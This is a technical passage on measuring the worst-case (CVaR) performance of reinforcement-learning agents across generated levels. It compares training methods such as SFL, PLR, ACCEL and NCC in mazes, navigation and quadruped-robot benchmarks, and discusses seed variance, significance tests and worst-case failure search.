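A different kind of smoothness could save many more episodes. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) describes results for cases where the expected outcome varies smoothly from one scenario to the next. A statistical model fitted across scenarios can then pool their information, and if this variation is smooth enough, a small, fixed number of inner samples per scenario suffices however large the budget grows. This might suit terrain described by a few numbers, such as slope and step height, where similar levels should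 have similar success rates. It suits mazes less well, since moving one wall can turn a short route into a long one.

### What to report

A CVaR figure is hard to interpret without the details of how it was estimated. A published evaluation should state:

- how the levels were generated, which solvability filter was applied and what share of levels it removed;
- the number of levels, each value of α and the number of levels in each tail;
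- the number of ranking episodes and scoring episodes per level, and whether they were separate;
- whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one, and what else varied between episodes on a level;
- how ties at the cut-off were handled;
- the same-episode and fresh-episode readings, along with the mean success rate;
- the number of training seeds, whether they shared the same test levels, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers;
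- the number of levels with no successes and, if no level failed, the limit of 3/N.

Publishing the number of successes on each level, separately for each seed and pass, would let readers recompute the tail at another α or with another estimator. For 10,000 levels, ten seeds and two passes, that is 200,000 small integers.

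## Comparing training methods level by level

CVaR scores each policy on its own worst levels, so two policies can have the same CVaR but fail on different levels. Suppose a test has 100 levels. Policy C always fails on levels 1–5, policy D always fails on levels 6–10, and each always completes the rest. Both have a mean success rate of 0.95 and a 5% CVaR of 0, as they would if D failed on levels 1–5 instead.

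### Scoring every method on the same hard levels

An evaluator can instead run every policy on one fixed set of hard levels. The result then depends on how they choose the set.

| Hard set | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| C's worst five levels | 0 | 1 |
| D's worst five levels | 1 | 0 |
| All ten | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher might test a new method on the levels where an older method fails and find that it completes most of them. This shows that the new method avoids most of the old one's failures, but the new method may fail on just as many other levels. Even the old method, retrained from another seed, could do well on this set if it failed on different levels this time.

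Choosing the levels with the lowest average success over all the methods gives extra weight to groups of similar methods. If the comparison also includes two variants of D that fail on the same levels as D, the average success rate is 0.75 on levels 1–5 and 0.25 on levels 6–10. The five hardest levels by this measure are the ones D fails, and C scores 1 on them. The benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues would be prone to this problem if it used levels chosen this way, because eight of its 14 methods belong to the ACCEL or PAIRED families.

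A rule that doesn't depend on the tested policies, such as selecting the mazes with the longest shortest path, avoids this bias, but the choice of rule still determines which skills count. On the Barkour robot, Gilewicz and colleagues compared DR trained on very easy terrain with a version of SFL, using two test sets that were not based on any method's failures. DR led by 59.5% to 31.1% on random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, while SFL led by 45.2% to 28.3% on a separate set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks.

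### Domination heat maps

Rutherford and colleagues also compare methods on all the sampled levels. For each level, they average each method's success rate over that method's seeds. They then draw a grid for two methods, X and Y, in which the cell at (x, y) shows how many levels X solves x% of the time and Y solves y% of the time.

With C as method X and D as method Y, all the levels fall in the corners of the grid.

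| Corner | Meaning | C and D fail on different levels | C and D fail on the same levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | Both succeed | 90 | 95 |
| Bottom right | Only X succeeds | 5 | 0 |
| Top left | Only Y succeeds | 5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | Both fail | 0 | 5 |

Levels on the diagonal are equally hard for both methods. X does better on levels below the diagonal and Y on levels above it, and the difference grows with distance from the diagonal. If nearly all the off-diagonal levels lie on one side, one method dominates the other. If many lie on both sides, each method has weaknesses that the other lacks.

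In Rutherford and colleagues' single-robot navigation results, many levels lie in the top-right corner because every method solves them. Gilewicz and colleagues use a logarithmic colour scale, which makes sparse cells visible but can also make a few levels look important.

Cells in the middle of the grid are ambiguous. A success rate of 50% could mean that the agent from every seed succeeds half the time, or that half of the agents always succeed and the other half always fail.

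### Wins, ties and sampling noise

Gilewicz and colleagues pool five seeds with eight episodes each, so each method has 40 episodes per level. Along with the heat map, they report the shares of levels that one method wins, loses and ties, the mean difference in success rate, and the mean absolute difference.

The shares don't reflect the size of a win, so 21 successes against 20 counts the same as 40 against 0. They are also sensitive to noise. Two identical policies with a true success rate of 0.5 on every level would tie on only about 9% of levels, and each would win about 46%.

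The mean difference between C and D is 0 because wins and losses cancel. Their mean absolute difference is 0.1 because they differ by 1 on ten of the 100 levels. But noise alone makes the absolute difference positive, so Gilewicz and colleagues compare it with the value expected from two identical policies.

Suppose X succeeds in 24 of 40 episodes on a level and Y in 16, a difference of 0.2. The reference assumes that both have the same true success rate, equal to their average of 0.5. X's successes plus Y's failures then follow a binomial distribution with 80 trials, and X's lead is that total minus 40. The average distance of the total from 40 is

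40 × C(80, 40)/2⁸⁰ ≈ 3.56

where C(80, 40) is the number of ways to choose 40 items from 80. Dividing by 40 episodes gives a reference of 0.089. For other success rates p and n episodes, it is approximately 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)), which is about 0.05 at p = 0.9. It is 0 when both methods always succeed.

The observed difference of 0.2 is more than twice the reference, but identical policies would show a difference at least this large about 9% of the time, so one such level is weak evidence of a real difference. Much of the noise averages out over 2,048 levels, so a mean absolute difference well above the average reference shows that the policies differ.

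A mean absolute difference above the reference doesn't show that the training methods differ. Suppose one method produces ten agents, and each always fails on a different five of 100 levels. An evaluator splits them into two groups of five and compares the groups as if they came from separate methods. On 50 levels, one group scores 0.8 and the other 1. Each group scores higher on 25 of these levels, and the mean absolute difference across all 100 is 0.10, almost four times the reference of 0.026. An evaluator with enough seeds could use such splits as a second reference for how much two groups of agents from the same method differ.

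Gilewicz and colleagues calculate their 95% interval for the mean difference by resampling levels, so it also leaves out the variation between training runs.

### Averaging over seeds before or after taking the tail

The heat map averages over seeds before comparing levels. Averaging over seeds before computing CVaR can hide failures, as in the earlier example with 20 agents, to a degree that depends on α. If each of five agents always fails on five of 100 levels and completes the rest, and no two agents fail on the same level, the average success rate is 0.8 on 25 levels and 1 on the other 75.

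| α | Average over seeds, then take CVaR | Take each seed's CVaR, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Averaging first is equivalent to scoring a random mixture of the five policies. Because CVaR is coherent, this never lowers the score. If all five agents failed on the same levels, both methods would give 0 at α = 5%, so a large gap between them indicates that the failures vary between training runs.

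Averaging first also makes the score depend on the number of seeds. The CVaR at 5% is 0.8 here but was 0.95 with 20 agents, while averaging the separate CVaRs gives 0 in both cases.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with medians over Atari games. Researchers usually average an algorithm's score on each game over a few runs, then take the median over games. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from the value with 100 runs by 0.03, which was more than a third of the algorithm's lead over a rival.

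Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of individual runs that exceed each possible score. For levels, an evaluator could plot the share of seed–level pairs above each success rate. In the example with five seeds, this plot would show that 5% of pairs have a success rate of 0, whereas the averages never fall below 0.8.

### Few seeds and failed runs

Most deep reinforcement learning studies use three to ten runs, according to Agarwal and colleagues, often because more would cost too much. That many runs are too few to describe how a method's results vary, especially if some runs fail completely.

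In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions did not differ significantly from a normal distribution. Others were skewed or had two peaks. On one pendulum task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and their scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean.

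Failed runs can distort significance tests. For each robot and set of levels, Gilewicz and colleagues identify a "top group", which contains the method with the best mean and every method that is not significantly worse under Welch's t-test (p ≥ 0.05). This test divides the difference between two means by its standard error and does not assume equal variances.

For the W01-TEK robot at a quarter of full difficulty, the best method was ACCEL-grow, a variant of ACCEL that also makes edited levels harder. It completed 91.2% of levels, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five seeds. PAIRED+BiBC, a variant of PAIRED whose two agents also learn to imitate each other, completed 70.3 ± 26.4%. Its test statistic is

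t = (91.2 − 70.3)/√(0.4²/5 + 26.4²/5) ≈ 1.8

The table compares it with DR on easy levels, using values recalculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Method | Success rate | Points below the best | t | t needed for significance | p | In the top group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED+BiBC | 70.3 ± 26.4% | 20.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.15 | Yes |
| DR on easy levels | 90.2 ± 0.7% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 | No |

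Gilewicz and colleagues point out this case and warn that being in the top group does not show that a method is as good as the best. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from PAIRED+BiBC being 54 points worse to 12 points better. The upper end would put its success rate at 103%, which suggests that the test's assumptions fit these data poorly.

A single failed run probably explains the wide spread. In a separate test on rough ground up to 10 cm high, the five PAIRED+BiBC agents could handle 8.0 ± 4.5 cm on average. Four agents at 10 cm and one at 0 would give these figures, and the results for downhill slopes and downward stairs fit the same pattern. The success rate of 70.3 ± 26.4% would then come from four agents near 82% and one near 23%.

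The fifth agent's failed run lowered PAIRED+BiBC's mean by about 12 points, but it also widened the spread enough to put the method in the top group. If that agent had also reached 82%, the standard deviation would have been much smaller and the test would have excluded the method from that group.

#### Many tests without correction

Gilewicz and colleagues form top groups for 20 combinations of robot and level set. Each group requires comparing the best method with the 13 others, which makes 260 comparisons in total, and they do not correct for multiple tests. If all 14 methods were equally good, a 5% error rate would still wrongly exclude a method from a top group about 13 times. The actual number would probably be higher, because each comparison is with whichever method happened to score best.

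A Bonferroni correction for 13 comparisons would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. DR on easy levels would then join the top group, and PAIRED+BiBC would stay in it. The correction reduces the number of methods excluded by chance, but it doesn't remove weak methods that stay in the group because their results vary widely.

#### Interquartile mean and probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues advise against sorting results into significant and not significant. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and two summary statistics that are less sensitive to extreme runs.

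The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five seeds, it usually drops the best and worst. If one run failed as described, PAIRED+BiBC would score about 82%, which is still well below ACCEL-grow's score.

This makes the interquartile mean useful for ranking typical performance from a few runs, but it discards the failures that a test of robustness should find. Gilewicz and colleagues also apply it to 25 normalised scores per method, from five seeds on each of five robots. The interquartile mean drops the lowest six scores, so if a method never learned to walk on one robot, all five of its scores on that robot could be removed. A confidence interval does not reveal such failures either. As Tanaka and Mahmood note, it measures uncertainty about the summary and narrows with more runs, however much the runs differ. They recommend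 showing every run and reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one method scores higher than a run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it for one robot, an evaluator compares every seed of the first method with every seed of the second and counts each tie as half a win. If four PAIRED+BiBC agents scored close to 82% and one close to 23%, ACCEL-grow would score higher in all 25 comparisons, and the probability would be 1. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so it would also be 1 if ACCEL-grow led by only a tenth of a point in every comparison.

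Agarwal and colleagues checked published claims on Procgen by estimating the probability that one method beats another. One method claimed to be better than PLR had only a 40–50% chance of beating it. Several other claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely.

More seeds would help with all of these problems, and adding them does not always require much compute. The 350 training runs in the quadruped benchmark took 306 GPU-hours, so doubling the number of seeds would add about 13 days on a single GPU. If a method fails in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing no failures would drop from 33% with five seeds to 11% with ten.

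## What the tests have found in mazes, navigation and walking robots

Reporting a tail as well as a mean is worth the extra work only if the two can lead to different conclusions. Three studies have measured both on the same trained agents, in mazes, simulated navigation and walking robots. In some comparisons, methods with nearly equal means had clearly different tails, but in others, ranking the methods by tail gave almost the same order as ranking them by mean.

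### Robot navigation: similar averages, different tails

Rutherford and colleagues introduced the CVaR test together with SFL, and applied both to the navigation simulator JaxNav. The robot detects walls with a simulated laser scanner with a 6 m range. It also receives its own speed and the direction of its goal, and it sets its driving and turning speeds. They compared SFL with DR, PLR, ACCEL and "robust" versions of PLR and ACCEL, which update the policy only on levels chosen for replay.

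The methods performed about equally well on average over all 10,000 solvable test levels, and each completed the vast majority. On the levels where each agent did worst, SFL had a higher success rate than the others, and this held over a wide range of α. Rutherford and colleagues present these results as curves rather than tables.

SFL's lead is not due to extra compute. SFL runs the policy on many random levels to find learnable ones, so Rutherford and colleagues gave it slightly fewer training updates to keep its total time close to ACCEL's. The robust versions of PLR and ACCEL took about twice as long as SFL and still performed worse on their worst levels.

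The only method to match SFL was the oracle that trains on solvable levels and ranks them by failure rate. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that training on regret works when a method can measure it, and that PLR and ACCEL do worse because they estimate it poorly. But the oracle also never trained on impossible levels, which could explain some of its success. A cleaner experiment changed only the score each method used to rank levels. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability, and SFL got worse when it used a common regret estimate.

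The levels that each method stored for training help to explain this. The figures below are averages over the course of training.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels that SFL searched | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

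Learnability cannot exceed 0.25, so the levels SFL selected were close to the maximum. PLR and ACCEL mostly stored levels that the agent already completed almost every time, and more practice on those does little to improve its performance on the levels where it does worst. Random levels were no better, because at least half were levels the agent nearly always completed and many of the rest were levels it almost never completed.

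Part of SFL's gain comes from simply avoiding those two extremes. When Rutherford and colleagues gave equal priority to every level that the agent completed sometimes but not always, the results were worse than with learnability but better than with PLR or ACCEL.

SFL's JaxNav levels stood out from PLR's for requiring a lot of turning and close manoeuvring around obstacles. They had slightly fewer walls than PLR's and only slightly longer routes, so choosing hard levels by wall count or route length would have missed most of this difficulty.

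Rutherford and colleagues proposed both SFL and the test it won, but poorly tuned rivals are unlikely to explain the result. The team tuned the shared learning settings for DR, then spent 60 tuning runs on SFL's own settings, 90 on PLR's and 270 on ACCEL's.

### Mazes and changing rules

Rutherford and colleagues tested agents in mazes with up to 60 walls. Most methods scored about the same on the standard hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly ahead on each agent's worst solvable random mazes. In JaxNav, however, SFL and the oracle also led on the hand-designed levels, so testing on such levels does not always miss the difference.

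They then repeated the test on 10,000 easier levels from each task, halving the maximum number of walls in the mazes to 30 and the maximum wall coverage in JaxNav to 30%. SFL kept a substantial lead in JaxNav. In the mazes, the tails became very similar, and the robust methods were slightly ahead at small α.

Rutherford and colleagues attribute this contrast to how the agents move. In the maze, every step goes as intended, so difficulty comes from the layout. With only 30 walls, the layout cannot be very complicated. A JaxNav robot has to steer and brake, which can go wrong even near a single obstacle. SFL's lead in the maze tail therefore depends on the level distribution, and an evaluator who tested only sparse mazes would have missed it.

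SFL also led in the other two settings. XLand-Minigrid is a grid of 13 × 13 tiles with four rooms, where each task has its own goal and rules for how objects interact. The tasks come from a database of three million, so ACCEL, which needs to edit levels, cannot be used. SFL beat DR and PLR on both average return and CVaR. In JaxNav with four robots, SFL led on the hand-designed maps and on a random sample of 100 maps, while PLR and ACCEL did no better than DR.

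### Mazes where true regret is available

Mazes are simple enough that a program can calculate the best achievable return, so a training method can use true regret instead of an estimate. Monette and colleagues did this with NCC (nonconvex-concave optimisation), their method in which the adversary is a probability distribution over stored levels. They trained ten agents per method and evaluated them using Rutherford and colleagues' CVaR protocol.

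NCC had a higher average solve rate than earlier methods on held-out mazes, although the learning curves overlapped considerably. The methods differed more clearly in CVaR, which was much higher for NCC with true regret than for any other method, including SFL and a version of NCC that used learnability. Monette and colleagues suggest that regret may produce more robust agents in the end, even if learnability makes learning faster, because the agent and the adversary have directly opposed goals in a game over regret.

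Accurate regret cannot be the whole explanation, because using it in PLR brought no improvement. The way NCC uses the score must also matter, and its longer training time may matter too. An NCC run on the mazes took about 62 minutes, compared with 28 for SFL, even though NCC ran on faster hardware. A comparison with equal compute would show how much of NCC's lead remains.

In XLand-Minigrid, where true regret is unavailable, NCC solved considerably more tasks than earlier methods when it used learnability as its score, but not when it used estimated regret. More compute does not explain this advantage, since NCC with learnability took 3.5 hours per run and SFL took 9.3.

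Bad estimates may be only part of the problem with regret in this task. Rutherford and colleagues tried a score that approximates true regret from measured success rates and is set to zero for levels the agent never completes. It matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, possibly because a level the agent completes once in a hundred attempts has high regret but gives it few successes to learn from.

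Monette and colleagues also ran tests in Craftax, an open-world game whose outcomes are graded rather than pass or fail. They replaced p(1 − p) with the standard deviation of an agent's returns on a level, and lowered this score for levels where the agent's mean return was far from the overall average. NCC and a version of SFL that used this score both beat PLR. In Craftax and XLand-Minigrid, the tail results roughly matched the ordinary ones.

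They left out JaxNav with one robot because its results are "highly saturated", meaning the methods already score close to the ceiling. The tail can still have room for improvement when the mean is saturated, as in the original JaxNav results, where the averages were nearly tied. But as agents improve, the tail at a given α also approaches its ceiling. Evaluators can then use harder levels or a smaller α, though a smaller α requires more levels for the same precision.

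### Walking robots at a quarter of full difficulty

The quadruped benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues is much larger, with 350 trained agents. Eight numbers describe the terrain in each level: the slope, the height and width of stairs, the roughness and its scale, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. Lowering the difficulty setting shrinks the obstacles, so stairs that are 4 cm high at full difficulty are 1 cm high at quarter difficulty. The policy has no view of the ground ahead, so it must react to what the robot's body and joints are doing.

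Their main test uses 2,048 random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, so the CVaR at 25% covers 512 levels. They estimate it by cross-fitting, with four episodes per pass.

- DR-easy trains on random levels at a tenth of full difficulty.
- Terrain-CL adapts a curriculum that is common in legged robotics. It gives each group of 32 simulated robots one terrain and enlarges the obstacles whenever at least half of the group succeeds.
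- ACCEL-LP is a version of ACCEL that ranks levels by how much the agent's return has risen since its last visit.

The table gives success rates in per cent for selected methods, along with their success on flat ground.

| Robot | Method | Mean | CVaR at 25% | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | DR | 84.5 | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow | 91.2 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Go1 | DR | 34.9 | 27.4 | 65.7 |
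| Go1 | Terrain-CL | 62.3 | 60.9 | 68.6 |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | 64.0 | 63.7 | 68.9 |
| Go2 | DR | 20.0 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL | 34.1 | 28.9 | 63.6 |
| Barkour | DR | 20.9 | 13.4 | 90.9 |
| Barkour | DR-easy | 59.5 | 48.4 | 92.9 |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | 60.1 | 51.9 | 92.6 |
| Spot | ACCEL | 17.4 | 12.5 | 61.3 |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC | 17.9 | 11.8 | 62.8 |

On four of the robots, the methods rank almost the same by CVaR as by mean, so those that completed more levels overall generally also did better on the hardest ones. On Go2, all 14 methods are in the same order. On Go1 the first 11 places are the same, and on Barkour the only reversal is between DR-easy and ACCEL-LP, whose means differ by half a point. W01-TEK has a few more changes among methods with similar scores, but the same leader. Gilewicz and colleagues report that on these robots the top group for CVaR is either the top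 group for the mean or part of it.

Spot is the exception. The means of all 14 methods lie within 3.8 points of each other. PAIRED+BiBC has the highest mean, at 17.9%, but its CVaR of 11.8% is 0.7 points below those of ACCEL and PAIRED+UniBC. A Welch test recalculated from the published figures gives p ≈ 0.03 for each CVaR difference, without correction for multiple tests.

#### What the quarter-difficulty test rewards

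The test terrain comes from the same generator as the training levels but is much easier than most of them. Five of the eight numbers set the size of obstacles. A level drawn uniformly at full difficulty has all five within the quarter-difficulty range only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 draws on average. DR therefore almost never trains on levels like those in the test, while DR-easy, Terrain-CL and the ACCEL methods do train on easy terrain.

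Small gaps seem to account for much of the difference. Gilewicz and colleagues measured the widest gap that each method's agents could cross half the time on otherwise flat ground. On Barkour, only six methods managed any gap: DR-easy, Terrain-CL and the four ACCEL methods. These six also had the highest means on the quarter-difficulty levels, from 51.1% to 60.1%, while the best of the other eight reached 36.4%. Gaps in the test are up to 1.5 cm wide relative to the robot's size. An agent that trips on all of them would fail many levels, which would lower both its mean and its tail.

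SFL, which had the best tail results in JaxNav, does poorly here, with a CVaR of 39.9% on Go1 and 19.4% on Barkour. This is not an exact test of the original method, because Gilewicz and colleagues rank the levels in PLR's store by learnability, whereas the original regularly searches thousands of new random levels. Their version also draws its new levels at full difficulty, where agents for most of these robots rarely succeed and learnability is usually close to zero.

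The rankings on Go1 and Barkour may also depend on the amount of training. Success rates on both robots were still rising when training ended after a billion simulation steps.

### Why a tail can equal the mean

DR's mean on W01-TEK is 84.5% and its CVaR is 84.6%. Either the levels are all about equally hard for this robot, or four episodes per level are too few to identify the harder ones.

To see how large a difference four episodes would miss, suppose that true success rates across levels followed a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, with a mean of 84.5% and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The true CVaR at 25% would be about 71%, and cross-fitting with four episodes per pass would give about 78% on average. That is too high, but still more than six points below the mean. The benchmark found no drop at all, so its levels must be much more alike than in this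 example.

Other measurements support this explanation. W01-TEK agents trained with DR succeed on 87.3% of attempts on flat ground, so the terrain lowers their success rate by less than three percentage points. At a quarter of full difficulty, upward steps are at most 1.25 cm high, and these agents manage 4 cm steps about half the time. Most of their failures would probably occur on flat ground too, for instance because of a command to turn. Such failures can happen on any level, so ranking the levels does not isolate them.

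The same explanation fits the best methods on Go1. ACCEL-LP has a mean of 64.0% and a CVaR of 63.7%, only a little below its 68.9% on flat ground and the limit of about 70% that turning commands impose on this robot. DR-trained agents do almost as well on flat ground, but on the test levels their mean falls to 34.9% and their CVaR to 27.4%. The terrain lowers their performance, and they do clearly worse on some levels than on others.

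Where a gap between mean and tail appears, noisy ranking probably makes it look too small. If success rates on Go1 under DR follow a beta distribution, the published mean and CVaR imply a true CVaR of about 19%, compared with the published 27.4%. For DR-easy on Barkour, the same calculation gives about 40% instead of 48.4%. In both cases, the published gap would be only about half the true gap. These estimates are rough because the real distributions may have another shape.

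### Full difficulty and the floor

Gilewicz and colleagues fitted the range of terrain to the robot W01-TEK, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for it. Full difficulty is too hard for the other robots. The table shows Terrain-CL's mean success rate (%) as difficulty increases.

| Robot | Flat | Quarter | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 89.6 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 43.5 |
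| Go1 | 68.6 | 62.3 | 50.6 | 19.1 |
| Go2 | 63.6 | 34.1 | 17.1 | 3.0 |
| Barkour | 92.6 | 60.1 | 29.2 | 5.0 |

On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method completes more than 5% of full-difficulty levels. This creates a floor effect, in which all the scores are so close to zero that they give little evidence about which method is better. Even a large proportional difference is then small in absolute terms. On Barkour, Terrain-CL succeeds five times as often as DR, but the difference is only four percentage points.

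The next table gives the mean and CVaR at full difficulty, along with the mean on solvable levels. A level counts as solvable if at least one trained policy for the same robot completed it.

| Robot | Method | Mean, all levels | CVaR at 25%, all levels | Mean, solvable levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | DR | 36.0 | 16.0 | 36.9 |
| W01-TEK | SFL | 40.3 | 18.3 | 41.2 |
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-SFL | 40.5 | 23.6 | 41.3 |
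| W01-TEK | Terrain-CL | 43.5 | 24.6 | 44.4 |
| Go1 | DR | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Go1 | Terrain-CL | 19.1 | 9.9 | 21.4 |
| Go2 | DR | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Go2 | ACCEL | 4.4 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Barkour | DR | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | 5.0 | 2.3 | 8.8 |

DR trains on exactly this level distribution, yet it is not in the top group for any robot. This is probably because the robot falls too often and too early on this terrain to learn to cross it.

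Scores remain low even after removing levels that no policy completed. Judging by the ratio of the two means, the filter kept about 89% of levels for Go1 and 57% for Barkour. On the remaining Barkour levels, the best method succeeds less than 9% of the time.

The CVaR figures near zero are misleading. If a method's mean success rate is 5%, it fails all four ranking episodes on at least 81% of levels (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and any variation between levels raises the share). The worst quarter is then an arbitrary selection from these tied levels. Terrain-CL's CVaR of 2.3% on Barkour is therefore an average over some of the levels with no successes in four attempts, rather than over the true worst quarter. The true CVaR must be close to zero, because about 43% of these levels were not completed by any policy.

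A CVaR restricted to solvable levels would measure what these tests are meant to measure, but Gilewicz and colleagues report only the mean on those levels. With four ranking episodes, such a CVaR would have the same problem with ties. More episodes would help, as would lowering the difficulty so that agents succeed more often. Gilewicz and colleagues lowered the difficulty, using a quarter of full difficulty for their main test.

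#### Two methods with equal means on W01-TEK

At full difficulty, scores on W01-TEK are far enough from both the maximum and the minimum for CVaR to add information to the mean. SFL and ACCEL-SFL have almost the same mean, 40.3% and 40.5%, but their CVaRs are 18.3% and 23.6%. Both methods rank training levels by learnability. SFL draws new levels at full difficulty, while ACCEL-SFL starts from easy levels and gradually edits them into harder ones. Starting from easy levels may have improved the agent's performance on its worst terrain and reduced it somewhat elsewhere.

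A Welch test on the published figures gives p ≈ 0.002 for the difference in CVaR. This pair stands out among the 91 possible pairs of methods, so the evidence is weaker than that value suggests. Terrain-CL leads on both measures, but its lead over ACCEL-SFL is significant only on the mean (p ≈ 0.02), not on CVaR (p ≈ 0.3).

### When the tail changes the ranking

In all three studies, the tail was most informative when the methods had similar means. Methods that were nearly tied on average in JaxNav differed in the tail, and methods with close means ranked differently in the tail on Spot and on W01-TEK at full difficulty. On Barkour at a quarter of full difficulty, the means ranged from 20.9% to 60.1%, and ranking by the tail gave almost the same order as ranking by the mean. All 14 methods succeed on about 90% or more of flat-ground attempts on Barkour, so the spread comes from how well they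 handle terrain. Small gaps in the terrain probably matter most, and since nearly every test level has them, they affect both the mean and the tail.

The choice of α also limits the values CVaR can take. For a policy with mean success rate m, CVaR over levels lies between the pooled-episode figure, max(0, 1 − (1 − m)/α), and m itself. With a mean of 0.99, it can range from 0.9 to 0.99 at α = 0.1, and from 0 to 0.99 at α = 0.01.

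| α | Lowest possible CVaR | Highest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.99 |

When agents complete nearly every level, averaging over the worst 25% of levels can barely separate them, but averaging over the worst 1% can. This is why small values of α mattered in JaxNav and the mazes. On W01-TEK at a quarter of full difficulty, DR's mean of 84.5% would allow a CVaR as low as 38% even at α = 25%, so the measure could have revealed weak levels, but the robot had few of them.

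The agreement between mean and tail on the walking robots applies only to the worst quarter of levels. If a robot almost always failed on a particular 1% of terrains, its CVaR at 25% would fall by at most four points. Four ranking episodes would identify such terrains fairly well, but 1% of the test is only about 20 levels, too few to compare methods precisely.

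## Searching for failures that random sampling misses

The worst levels in a random sample can be much easier than the worst levels the generator can produce. Suppose an agent completes every level except those of one rare type, which makes up 0.01% of the level distribution. A test of 10,000 random levels contains one level of this type on average, but 37% of such tests contain none.

The true CVaR at 1% is 0.99, because the rare type makes up a hundredth of that tail. With 10,000 levels the estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, so an evaluator can hardly distinguish this agent from one that never fails. At α = 0.01% the true CVaR is 0, but the tail of a 10,000-level sample is then a single level. An evaluator would need 30,000 levels for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the rare type.

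A single solvable level that the agent always fails refutes the claim that it completes every solvable level. A search for such a level can concentrate on the kinds of levels where the agent is likely to fail.

### Mazes that need a key

Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the usual maze. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both, because another route leads to the goal. In a very small share, the door blocks every route, so the agent must fetch the key first. If one random maze in a thousand were like this, an agent that never used the key could still have a mean success rate of 0.999 and a CVaR at 1% of 0.9.

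To test this skill directly, they used eight hand-designed mazes that all require the key. The table gives mean success rates (%) over eight training runs per method. The "No key" column comes from separate agents, trained and tested on mazes without keys or doors. The other columns are labeled by the size of the training mazes, and all use the same eight test mazes.

| Method | Score for ranking levels | No key | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
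|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | none | 76 | 52 | – | – |
| SFL | learnability | 88 | 68 | – | – |
| PLR | PVL | 75 | 3 | – | – |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83 | 29 | – | – |
| PLR | MNA | 92 | 84 | 77 | 43 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 87 | 45 | – | – |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86 | 72 | – | – |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91 | 90 | 57 | 31 |
| DEGen | MNA | 96 | 93 | 78 | 80 |

The older regret estimates are PVL, which is high when episodes go better than the agent predicted, and MaxMC, which is high when the agent's best return on a level exceeds its predictions. The new estimate, MNA, is high when an episode falls short of the best prospects the agent had during it.

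PLR with PVL completes only 3% of attempts on the key mazes, compared with 52% for DR. An agent that can't open the door does no better in these mazes than its value estimate predicts, so PVL ranks them low and PLR rarely replays them. PAIRED has a similar problem, because its antagonist trains on the same levels and hasn't learned to use the key either.

Larger training mazes make the problem worse. Between 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes, PLR falls from 77% to 43% and ACCEL from 57% to 31%. Results for 13 × 13 mazes are less comparable because those agents trained for twice as many updates. Mead and colleagues attribute the decline to random generation, which becomes less likely to produce a useful level with a key as the maze grows. Randomly generated test sets would be less likely to include such levels for the same reason.

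DEGen stays at about 80%. It trains a level generator that fills in the maze as the agent explores, so the generator gets quick feedback on each piece it places and can learn to put a locked door in the agent's way. Each run takes about 26 hours, compared with six or seven for ACCEL and PLR.

### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Researchers searched for worst cases before CVaR tests over levels appeared. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues looked for environment settings to which agents with high average performance had failed to generalise. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) also used the search to estimate how often an agent fails.

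A reliable agent fails too rarely for random sampling to reveal its weaknesses. One agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of this agent fell much more often, and the training records already included their failures. The method uses these records in five steps.

1. During training, save the starting level of each episode, the stage of training, the amount of exploration noise and whether the agent failed.
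2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. Let f(θ) be its prediction for the finished agent on level θ.
3. Draw a level from the ordinary distribution and accept it with probability √f(θ). If it is rejected, draw again without running the agent.
4. Run the agent on the accepted level, and record C = 1 for a failure or C = 0 for a success.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until n episodes are complete, then weight each failure to correct for the uneven sampling.

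The estimated failure probability is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ C_i × Z/√f(θ_i)

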